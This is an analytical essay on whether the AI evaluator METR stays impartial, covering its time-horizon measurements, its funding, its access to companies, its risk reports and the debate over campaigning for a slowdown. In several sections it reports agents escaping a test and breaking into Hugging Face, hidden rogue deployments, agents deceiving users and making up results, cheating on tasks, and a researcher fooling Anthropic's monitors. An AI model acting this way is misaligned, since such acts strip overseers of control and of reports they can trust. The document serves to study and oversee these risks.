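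In the January note, METR's researcher argues that even errors of this kind would have little effect on the doubling time, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. A rough calculation supports this for the long-run trend. If METR is right about the shortest tasks but the longest ones take a tenth of the time it assumes, the range shrinks from 10,000-fold to 1,000-fold, or from about 13 doublings to 10. A doubling time of seven months would then become a little over nine, which is still very fast.

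Witkin's objection is more damaging to claims that progress has recently sped up, because those claims depend mainly on the long tasks, and for most of these METR has only estimates of how long a person would need. The January note concedes that if the estimates are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

In November 2026 Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, quantified the gap between the trend and AI's performance in research at OpenAI and Google. He found that AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's data were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

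METR had expected part of this gap, since an expert in a particular field can be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. Naam attributes much of the rest to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks tend to leave out because a program must be able to mark the answers. He doesn't accuse METR of slanting its results, and he notes that it has been working on more realistic tests.

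Naam made choices too. His figures of 33 and 41 compare the companies' data with time horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not with horizons that METR measured. He also chose the 80% success rate, a weak point of METR's method. According to the January note, METR calculated 80% horizons partly as an afterthought, and its curve is too simple to estimate them independently of the 50% figure.

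OpenAI's agents look much better when the required success rate is lower. Using OpenAI's research data, an optimist can say that they complete nearly half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while a sceptic can say that they are reliable only on tasks that would take a person up to 16 minutes.

Which success rate is more useful depends on the consequences of a failure. If a researcher can spot a bad answer in a minute and try again, 50% may be enough. If a mistake could delete a hospital's records, even 80% is much too low. This is inductive risk again, but here the person who uses the AI bears the consequences and can choose the threshold.

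Naam's main point holds despite these objections. He notes that METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, an 80% time horizon of four hours. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI, whose researchers were presumably using newer models by October. METR's graph is a reasonable guide to the long-run pace of improvement on tidy software tasks, but a poor guide to how much ordinary research AI can do.

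### Can findings still be impartial?

An organisation that takes no position on AI progress still has to decide how to score cheating and what to call a graph. Some of these decisions depend on its values, but its findings can still be impartial.

Thresholds are the most difficult case. An evaluator that announces danger at a probability of 10% but safety only above 90% treats the two sides differently, even if its reasons are sensible. It can still issue the warning if it also publishes the probability, so that people who weigh the consequences differently can draw their own conclusions. Jeffrey's advice is therefore a good rule for findings, even if nobody can follow it perfectly. Rudner still held to objectivity, and thought scientists should be precise about which value judgements they had made and which others they might have made.

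METR came close to this with GPT-5.6 Sol. It had a standard rule for handling cheating, published the estimates that two other rules would have given, and warned readers against relying on any of the numbers. The standard rule gave the lowest of the three estimates, although many METR staff worry about fast progress.

A title is harder to make impartial because it has room for only one or two findings. METR could check for bias by writing two titles before its next trial, one for a speed-up and one for a slowdown of the same size. If one title had more caveats than the other, METR's staff could correct the difference before they knew the result.

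## Can METR warn of catastrophe and still assess companies impartially?

METR says its highest priority is that its assessments of companies are "accurate and impartial". But it does not claim to be indifferent to what they show, or to be neutral in the way Epoch AI does. It publishes evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and its main fear is that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

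In principle, METR can do both. A fire inspector who wants fewer fires can still judge fairly whether a particular hotel's alarms work. But she might fail a safe hotel because she is so afraid of fire, or pass a dangerous one because she needs the owner's permission to come back. METR is suspected of both kinds of bias, because it warns of catastrophe and relies on companies for access.

As an organisation, METR does not call for slower AI development. In its mission statement, it says that advanced AI could do enormous good as well as enormous harm, and calls for early warnings and ways to verify what developers are doing about the risks. METR therefore takes a position on losing control of AI, which hardly anybody wants, but not on whether AI should advance.

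METR is less neutral on policy than Epoch. It employs policy staff, and METR's *动态*, the Chinese version of its list of posts, includes five replies to US government consultations between 2023 and 2025. In one, METR suggested priorities for the White House's AI plan, which Epoch's rule against policy recommendations would presumably forbid. METR is more cautious about advising developers. It has written example safety frameworks for them, but METR's *Published company policies* describes these as illustrations, not recommendations.

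### Barnes, Painter and Cotra

In May 2026 METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, made a public statement that goes well beyond METR's mission, which Haggstrom quotes at length in *The situation we are in*. Barnes wrote that outsiders often assume experts are on top of the AI situation and that, as an expert, she wanted to make clear they are not. She thinks developers are probably on track to build AI that could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity, quite possibly within a few years. She called the work chaotic and rushed, and said METR and similar groups were struggling to keep up. She thinks any "reasonable" civilisation would be going "much more slowly and carefully", because getting the benefits of AI a little sooner matters little compared with the risk of an irreversible mistake.

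Some of what Barnes wrote is factual, such as her claim that models regularly violate their users' intentions, which METR's published work supports. Her judgement about speed also depends on values, and she labelled it as her own opinion. Sevilla, who runs Epoch, weighs the same things differently and would accept a considerable risk so that people alive today can benefit.

Readers don't always separate Barnes from METR, however. Haggstrom had been giving similar warnings for years, but he thinks hers carry much more weight because she can see what is happening inside the leading companies. She can do so largely because the companies give METR access. A company might reasonably worry that giving this access also lends authority to calls for the company to slow down.

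Chris Painter, METR's president, was more restrained when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The hearing came after OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. Painter told the senators that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

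He also urged the government and AI companies to tell the public more about what the leading models can do, how well safeguards work and when agents misbehave (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). He said agents now do so much, so quickly, that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted to go further and make developers pay for the damage their agents cause. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

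Painter was recommending a policy, but people on either side of these disagreements could use the information he asked for. A senator who wants strict liability and a senator who thinks the danger is exaggerated both need to know how often agents cause damage.

The proposal would also suit METR, since more disclosure means more work for organisations that can interpret it. METR would benefit in the same way from its July proposal that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of serious AI incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR thinks these researchers need, including the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. A good investigation probably needs all this, but few groups are as well placed as METR to carry one out.

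The hardest case is Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff. She and two other outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack for six days. She then wrote on her own Substack that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. She expected that leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company within six months. The investigation established much of what the agents had done, but the 50% figure was Cotra's own judgement.

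Senator Bernie Sanders invited Cotra to a private briefing for senators on 16 September, alongside the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The planned topics included a pause in AI development. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* described Cotra as an "independent researcher" and said that none of the three had a direct stake in how Congress wrote the rules. Cotra is independent of OpenAI, but her employer, METR, makes recommendations to governments and could gain work from new rules. METR can't choose how journalists describe its staff, but it could ask staff to state at such events whether they are speaking for METR.

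### Money, access and consent

METR's main safeguard is that it takes no payment from AI companies for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies.

The rule about employees could cost METR a lot in donations. In November 2026 Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which could make many of its staff rich, and some of them would probably like to support AI safety research. The rule, as worded on METR's website, doesn't mention former employees or outside shareholders, who could have much the same financial interest.

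METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy for its company assessments, in which it promises to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose any remaining ones in the relevant report.

METR can afford these rules. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED) and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR's funding looks more varied than Epoch's, nearly all of which comes from Coefficient Giving, but METR doesn't list the amounts, so one donor could still be providing most of the money.

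METR also needs some access that it can't buy, though. If companies stopped giving it free access to their public models, it could presumably pay to use them, but only a developer can let outsiders test a model it hasn't released or interview the people who trained it.

METR has no legal power to demand this access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes an earlier period when METR had only informal arrangements with companies and wanted formal ones. By 2026 METR was using lawyers, who helped negotiate the agreements for a joint assessment of four companies (Neal & Leroy, 2026). A written agreement clarifies what each side may do, but a company can still refuse to sign the next one.

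Companies also want to review METR's reports before publication to protect confidential information. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR left out some details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. He thought such a review was reasonable because METR had not intended the report as robust oversight.

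METR keeps some information about itself confidential too. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes a policy that sorts information into six levels of secrecy and covers METR's relationships with AI companies, its policy work and its funding. METR couldn't work with unreleased models without keeping secrets, but its secrecy means outsiders depend heavily on METR to disclose its conflicts of interest.

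### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assesses whether AI agents working inside AI companies could escape human control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used those models. METR examined what the agents could do, whether they might attempt something harmful and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

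METR was most concerned about a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the coming months.

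METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by breaking out of a test environment or making up results. It concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour, which have produced some of the most alarming headlines about AI.

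METR was similarly balanced about Anthropic's monitoring software. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR pointed out that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. The most advanced models have to write out their reasoning when they work on hard problems, which gives monitors something like those notes. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to do what its researcher had done.

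These findings favoured neither the companies nor the people who fear a catastrophe. METR reported the agents' motive to start a rogue deployment, which it could have played down to please the companies. It also reported how hard it would be for agents to hide a large one, which it could have left out if it had only wanted to frighten people.

Relying on the companies' consent may still have affected the results. The assessment covers only the four companies that agreed to take part. xAI, which has given METR access to its models for other work, was not among them. If less careful companies are less likely to agree, METR's picture of the industry will be too reassuring. Some of the incidents also came from the companies' private reports, so a company that reported its problems could look worse than one that kept quiet.

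### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which its staff had worked on at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

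In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of the evidence. METR received test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, records of how much code Anthropic's staff and agents produced, and internal surveys from Anthropic. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

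Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released, which outsiders could not have tested without the company's permission.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic using AI in its own research, mainly to assist human researchers rather than replace them.

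METR probably wasn't looking for the acceleration it found. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of its staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Some of the team remained unconvinced. METR disclosed these disagreements and gave reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index concentrates on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make its recent progress look faster. METR also gave reasons why the estimate might be too low, such as the further automation of research.

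METR's treatment of staff surveys is a good test of its impartiality. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its staff, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

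In the November assessment, one survey result suggested there was cause for alarm. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR called this very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort and partly because faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. It described its interviews and surveys as consistent with a doubling, but didn't use the 12-fold figure to argue for a larger increase. So METR was sceptical of surveys whichever conclusion they supported.

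METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still say whether there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It could also publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

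Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his. But he thought that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, and he called the information commercially sensitive. Both are plausible reasons for secrecy, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell which one led to a particular redaction.

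The result helped people who fear runaway progress. It also suited Anthropic, because evidence of faster progress could attract investors just before the company's share sale, and it supported the call that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made in September for the industry to slow down. McCandlish's agreement with METR is therefore weak confirmation, since both Anthropic and METR had reasons to accept a high figure.

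But METR also criticised its host, Anthropic. After comparing Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other data, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV. In the public report, Anthropic had said it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, as Benzinga (2026) reported.

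METR's estimate of a doubling could be consistent with this, because METR compared Anthropic's progress with its past progress, while Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI. Suppose the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would then be working at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast ($2 / 1.2$). This rough calculation ignores any help from AI in the earlier period, but the result fits what Anthropic said in August. METR's criticism presumably rests on other evidence, and readers can't see enough of it to judge who was right.

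After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra thought the company had already passed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This was a stronger conclusion than her colleagues drew, and she presented it as her own reading.

### Is METR too close to the companies?

The best evidence for this charge is how much control the companies have over who investigates them. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face attack did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony. They suggest that this body work with METR, so they seem to object to the arrangement more than to METR itself.

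OpenAI says its agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters between 13 and 19 July. METR's investigation did not cover what the agents did next, so the public still depends mainly on OpenAI for that information.

In the November assessment, METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected and analysed data and gave feedback. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration. But people who help to analyse the data can influence an assessment without asking for any particular result. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

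METR may also benefit from staying on good terms with Anthropic. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading AI companies, and named METR as a suitable choice.

METR's best reply is that it criticises Anthropic in public. In March 2026 it reported that its researcher had found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, and in May it published its critical review of the February risk report. Anthropic still invited METR back in August and gave it what METR called "unprecedented access". METR has also agreed with Anthropic, for example about the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, after reading an unredacted version of the company's assessment. We would expect an impartial assessor to agree with a company sometimes.

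METR has so far kept its access to Anthropic despite criticising the company. This is reassuring, but Anthropic wants a reputation for safety and may tolerate criticism that another company would not. Readers also can't see any criticism that METR softened or decided not to make. METR could help them by publishing, after each assessment, a list of the access it requested and what the company refused, as far as confidentiality allows.

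### Does METR lean towards alarm?

Other critics could say that METR is too ready to see danger. Its chief executive thinks AI may soon be capable of causing human extinction, and its mission is to prevent catastrophic mistakes. It has received money from Longview Philanthropy and on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on catastrophic risks. METR would also probably raise less money if people stopped worrying about losing control of AI.

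The best reply is that METR has published results that don't suit this outlook. In one of its trials, AI tools slowed software developers down. It also scored GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cautiously and found limits on what rogue agents could do. An organisation determined to spread alarm would have handled at least some of these cases differently.

These examples show that METR reports reassuring results when it gets them, but not that it looks for them as hard as it looks for danger. It studies how agents might escape and whether anyone would notice, but not how many diseases AI might help to cure. As with Epoch, this choice of subjects needn't make individual findings less impartial, but it does mean the findings aren't enough to decide whether AI should advance more slowly. Barnes's answer to that question depends on how she weighs benefits that METR doesn't measure.

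Her views matter more when METR can't publish its evidence. Critics can examine the time-horizon chart in detail, whatever they think of Barnes, because METR has explained its method and released much of its data. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic can examine the November assessment that closely. A senator who knows that METR's chief executive wants AI to progress much more slowly might reasonably hesitate to accept a finding of rapid acceleration when the best evidence for it is secret.

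METR could make such findings easier to trust without asking Barnes to keep her opinions to herself. Its researchers could write down the results they expect before each assessment, and METR could publish these forecasts with the report. Readers would then know how many of the researchers had been surprised by the acceleration at Anthropic, and by how much.

METR could also ask Anthropic to show the full report to a few outsiders who doubt that AI is speeding up its own development, and let them say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. Anthropic would have to agree, but McCandlish's worry about giving rivals a roadmap would be a much smaller obstacle if these readers signed confidentiality agreements and didn't work for another developer.

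## Should evaluators campaign for a slowdown?

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, thinks AI development should go much more slowly, but METR does not campaign for that. Some people who share her fears think METR should. They trace the problem to 2023, when METR and others tried to persuade companies and governments to accept conditional commitments instead of asking for an immediate slowdown. These groups also built tests to show when the conditions were met.

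### The plan of 2023

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out what such a commitment should contain in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It asked each developer to name the capabilities it could not yet handle safely, the safeguards it would need and the tests that would give early warning. It also asked each developer to be prepared to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, and to let outsiders check that it was keeping its commitments.

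One of METR's examples is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't get this help and that nobody could steal the model. If the developer couldn't prevent this misuse, it would not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would stop developing models with that ability until its security improved.

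A promise to pause development only if dangerous capabilities appeared looked more achievable than a slowdown because people didn't have to agree about the danger first. Someone who wanted a moratorium and someone who thought it was too early to worry could both support it. Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea with METR, argued in 2023 that a broad consensus on conditional pausing would also make good regulation easier to pass.

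METR did not think voluntary promises would be enough, though its original post described these policies as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of catastrophe. A month later, METR edited the post after readers worried that it was offering the policies as a substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. METR added that its staff held different views on pausing.

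It also suggested an exception that would let a cautious developer continue if less careful rivals were pushing ahead and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. The company wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" was its commitment to pause or delay new models whenever its safety procedures couldn't keep up. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

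On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge. Karnofsky, who by then worked there, had pushed for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that the next level of safeguards would have required protecting models from state-backed hackers. He saw no way to do this in the time available without pausing, perhaps for years, and thought some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity.

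Karnofsky also thinks the plan's designers were wrong to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that one of its risks was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this the "grey zone". Suppose a company has promised to stop unless the chance of serious danger is below 5%, and a government will act only if it is above 50%. If the estimate were 20%, the company would have to stop, but the government would not restrain the company's rivals.

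Karnofsky says he also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, because under the pledge the opposite conclusion would have required a damaging pause. He doesn't think this pressure led the company to make any unreasonable decisions.

His account is candid about Anthropic's difficulties, but he is not impartial. One reader pointed out that he stands to become very rich through his wife if Anthropic goes public.

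Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on how firm the promise was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes a clause from the previous version that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. The company had also reserved the right to revise the policy. But he quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, though he thinks it was right to admit it early.

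### Why critics want evaluators to campaign

Habryka made the broadest case against the plan in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Gabriel Alfour made a related complaint about METR and AI Village, a public project in which AI agents work on tasks together. He thinks both should be doing "the straightforward thing" and calling for a pause. He adds that evaluators either miss what a model can do, and so make people overconfident, or help to improve it in public. Together with Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, these critics make roughly this argument:

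1. Evidence about AI doesn't move policymakers unless a recommendation comes with it.
2. Companies abandon conditional commitments when keeping them becomes expensive.
3. The people and money that went into measuring could have gone into campaigning.
4. Evaluators who want a slowdown should therefore ask for one.

Elmore makes the first point most forcefully. She says people once believed that test results would shock lawmakers into action. But lawmakers know little about advanced AI and have few precedents for its risks, so she thinks someone has to explain to them what the results mean.

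METR's chart reached a very large audience but didn't produce a slowdown, and neither did the campaigners who had a recommendation ready. Karnofsky replied to Habryka that he had seen roughly no appetite for limits on the size of training runs, and more for rules based on testing. Habryka pointed to SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made developers liable for some harms, and to calls in Congress to stop building data centres. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. These failures don't show which approach would have worked better with more support.

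Anthropic's decision is good evidence for the second point. As Habryka put it, "There are no ifs, there are also no thens." Anthropic had also relaxed its policy before February. *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* criticises an earlier change that weakened a security requirement shortly before it applied.

But a promise that a company may drop can still change what it does in the meantime. Karnofsky believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. This took work from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal helped coordinate them. The policy seems to have worked when the safeguards were difficult but possible, and failed when they would have required the company to stop.

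**Did measuring take people away from campaigning?** Habryka estimated that about 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding went into plans built around conditional commitments. Other participants in the discussion thought the estimate was too high. He withdrew part of the claim and now guesses that Anthropic's policy accounted for 15–20% of the safety work there.

Barnes replied that only around two or three of METR's staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. Another participant named 14 staff members with a history in the field. Barnes went through the list and said that most of them had never worked full-time on technical AI safety.

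Her answer deals with only part of the complaint, because a campaign mainly needs organisers, writers and people who can talk to politicians. Habryka said he considered these people more valuable. Still, nobody in the discussion showed that METR's staff would have become campaigners if METR hadn't existed. Some might have joined an AI company, and others might have been bad at campaigning. The critics are right that the field had to choose how to spend its money, but this is a stronger argument for donors to fund campaigns than for METR to become one.

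### What would be lost if evaluators campaigned?

Jim Babcock replied to Elmore that experts need measurements for their own decisions, even if no politician reads them. There is direct evidence for this. METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised some of the people who carried it out, and Coefficient Giving uses Epoch's figures when it decides what to fund. But an organisation could measure and campaign at the same time, so this is a reason to keep measuring but not, by itself, a reason to avoid campaigning.

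Another reply is that campaigners need evidence from people who are not campaigning. Campaigners do cite METR's chart, but they might find it just as useful if METR also called for a slowdown. That depends on whether campaigning makes experts less credible, which researchers have studied in other fields. Barnes's warning is slight evidence against the reply, since at least one campaigner gave it extra weight because of her position at METR.

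Evaluators who campaign might also lose access to unreleased models. This is plausible because companies can refuse to work with METR whenever they like, but nobody has a clear case of it happening. Anthropic invited METR back three months after Barnes's warning, but she was speaking for herself, and Anthropic's chief executive was about to call for a slowdown too. A company that opposed a slowdown might react differently to an official METR campaign.

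In the LessWrong discussion, Barnes said METR's strategy was to "be boring and neutral and straightforward, aim to explain not persuade". She expects that politicians may become much more willing to act at some point, and wants METR to be able to help them respond sensibly when they do. On this view, a measurement hasn't failed if it changes nothing in the year it is published. But METR could say this every year, so the argument needs some evidence that people use the measurements once they want to act.

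### Did measurement matter in 2026?

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

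By one count, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough because the count took employee numbers from LinkedIn.

Published measurements don't seem to have been the main reason for the letter. Anthropic cited its own research on AI systems that improve themselves, and others cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had become public shortly before. Mowshowitz reprints eight signatories' reasons, and none mentions METR, Epoch or a benchmark. One of the eight, from Google DeepMind, stressed that tests can't yet show whether an AI will keep behaving well when it matters.

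But people inside the companies need outside measurements least, because they use the models before anyone else. The letter is therefore weak evidence about whether such measurements influence politicians or the public. Researchers could use an anonymous survey to ask the signatories when they became worried, what evidence changed their minds and whether any of it came from an outside evaluator.

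The letter does offer some support for the thinking behind the 2023 plan. Mowshowitz argues that so many people could sign because they only had to support having the ability to slow down later, and didn't have to agree on the size of the danger. Nate Soares, who wants a much stronger response, thought the wording still played down the risk of extinction. A blunter letter might have been more accurate in his view, but fewer senior staff would probably have signed it.

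In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and for outside evaluators, such as METR, to work inside the leading companies. Whatever made him want a slowdown, evaluators contributed directly to the second proposal, because METR's staff had already shown that the arrangement was possible by working inside Anthropic.

His choice of METR doesn't prove that it benefited from not campaigning. He might not have named a group that campaigned against his company, but he might have been comfortable with one that campaigned for the slowdown he wanted.

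Mowshowitz notes that two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, turned the idea of a published safety framework into law. GovAI says that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for regulation. METR can therefore claim some influence on these laws through the policies it helped design, but this doesn't show that its test results persuaded legislators.

Karnofsky's explanation is that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. This fits the fact that legislators required frameworks after companies had published them. No company had paused, and in February Karnofsky thought no legislature had come close to requiring it. But company lobbying could have produced the same pattern.

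Laws that require audits depend on evaluators in another way, since auditors need to know what to test and how. METR has said it wants governments and other auditors to be able to use its methods. A researcher could check whether they do by comparing an audit law's successive drafts with METR's published work and interviewing the staff who wrote the drafts. If the staff took definitions or tests from METR, then METR helped to shape the law, and if they also say that a measurement led them to start the bill, the measurement helped to cause it.

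Researchers could easily test Elmore's claim about recommendations. They could send the same METR finding to several hundred legislators' offices, add a specific recommendation for a random half, and count how many in each group asked for a briefing or supported a relevant bill. The result would be better evidence than anecdotes about what politicians respond to.

### Three different proposals

People who say that measuring isn't enough may be asking for any of three things.

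**Evaluators could campaign themselves.** Epoch could hardly do this, because its staff disagree about whether faster progress is good, and its director thinks it is, on balance. METR's staff are more worried, but in 2023 they too disagreed about pausing. If METR campaigned for a slowdown, it would be siding with some employees against others, unless it hired only people who agreed.

**Other people could campaign with the evaluators' data, as some already do.** METR and Epoch would not have to change what they say, and they would remain free to publish results that embarrass the campaigners. This would answer the complaint about lost talent only if somebody paid for the campaigns.

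**Evaluators could state in advance what result should trigger action.** *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes how METR's policy team already helps to set the thresholds at which a developer should strengthen its security. But developers write the final policies and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did. If METR published its own triggers, a company could ignore them but couldn't quietly change them.

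Evaluators should choose the triggers before they see the results. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that we act on the promises we would have made in 2020, such as pausing if an AI behaved deceptively or broke out of containment in a simple test. Both have since happened. But someone who wants a pause today can easily pick conditions that AI has already met, and a sceptic can say that nobody sensible would have agreed to them then.

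Published triggers would make METR less neutral on policy, because it would be recommending action, even if only conditionally. They could also create the pressure that Karnofsky felt at Anthropic. An evaluator who knows that a high score will bring calls for a pause may hesitate to report one, or may be too eager to. A pause would not harm METR itself, so its staff should be less hesitant to report a high score than Anthropic's were.

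METR could start with the danger it has studied most closely. Before its next Frontier Risk Report, it could say what it would recommend if it found that a hidden group of agents could survive a company's serious attempt to shut them down. It could also say which results would lead it to recommend relaxing a safeguard, so readers could see whether it was as willing to reassure as to warn them.

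## How do other groups that track AI handle their own views?

The AI Futures Project both forecasts AI progress and campaigns to slow it down, as METR's critics want METR to do. Other groups state an outlook or a goal but campaign less directly, while official bodies work under mandates that limit what they can recommend or study.

### A forecaster with a recommendation

The AI Futures Project's first scenario, *AI 2027*, was a prediction. In it, AI systems take over coding in 2027 and lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, within about a year. In July 2026 the group published a second scenario, Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The announcement, *AI 2040*, describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

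Plan A recommends an international slowdown. According to Axios' *First look*, it proposes a deal between all major world powers and calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". Companies in several countries would develop AI gradually instead of racing in secret. They would publish everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work.

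Semafor reports that people who want faster AI development have criticised the plan. Others think it is too weak. One reader of the announcement wanted legal penalties for researchers who share advances in machine learning. A co-author of the plan replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a group that needs information from AI companies for its forecasts.

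Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Axios that recommending the right policy is still good even if the audience probably won't listen. In 2023, the designers of conditional commitments instead looked for a policy that people who disagreed about the danger could all accept.

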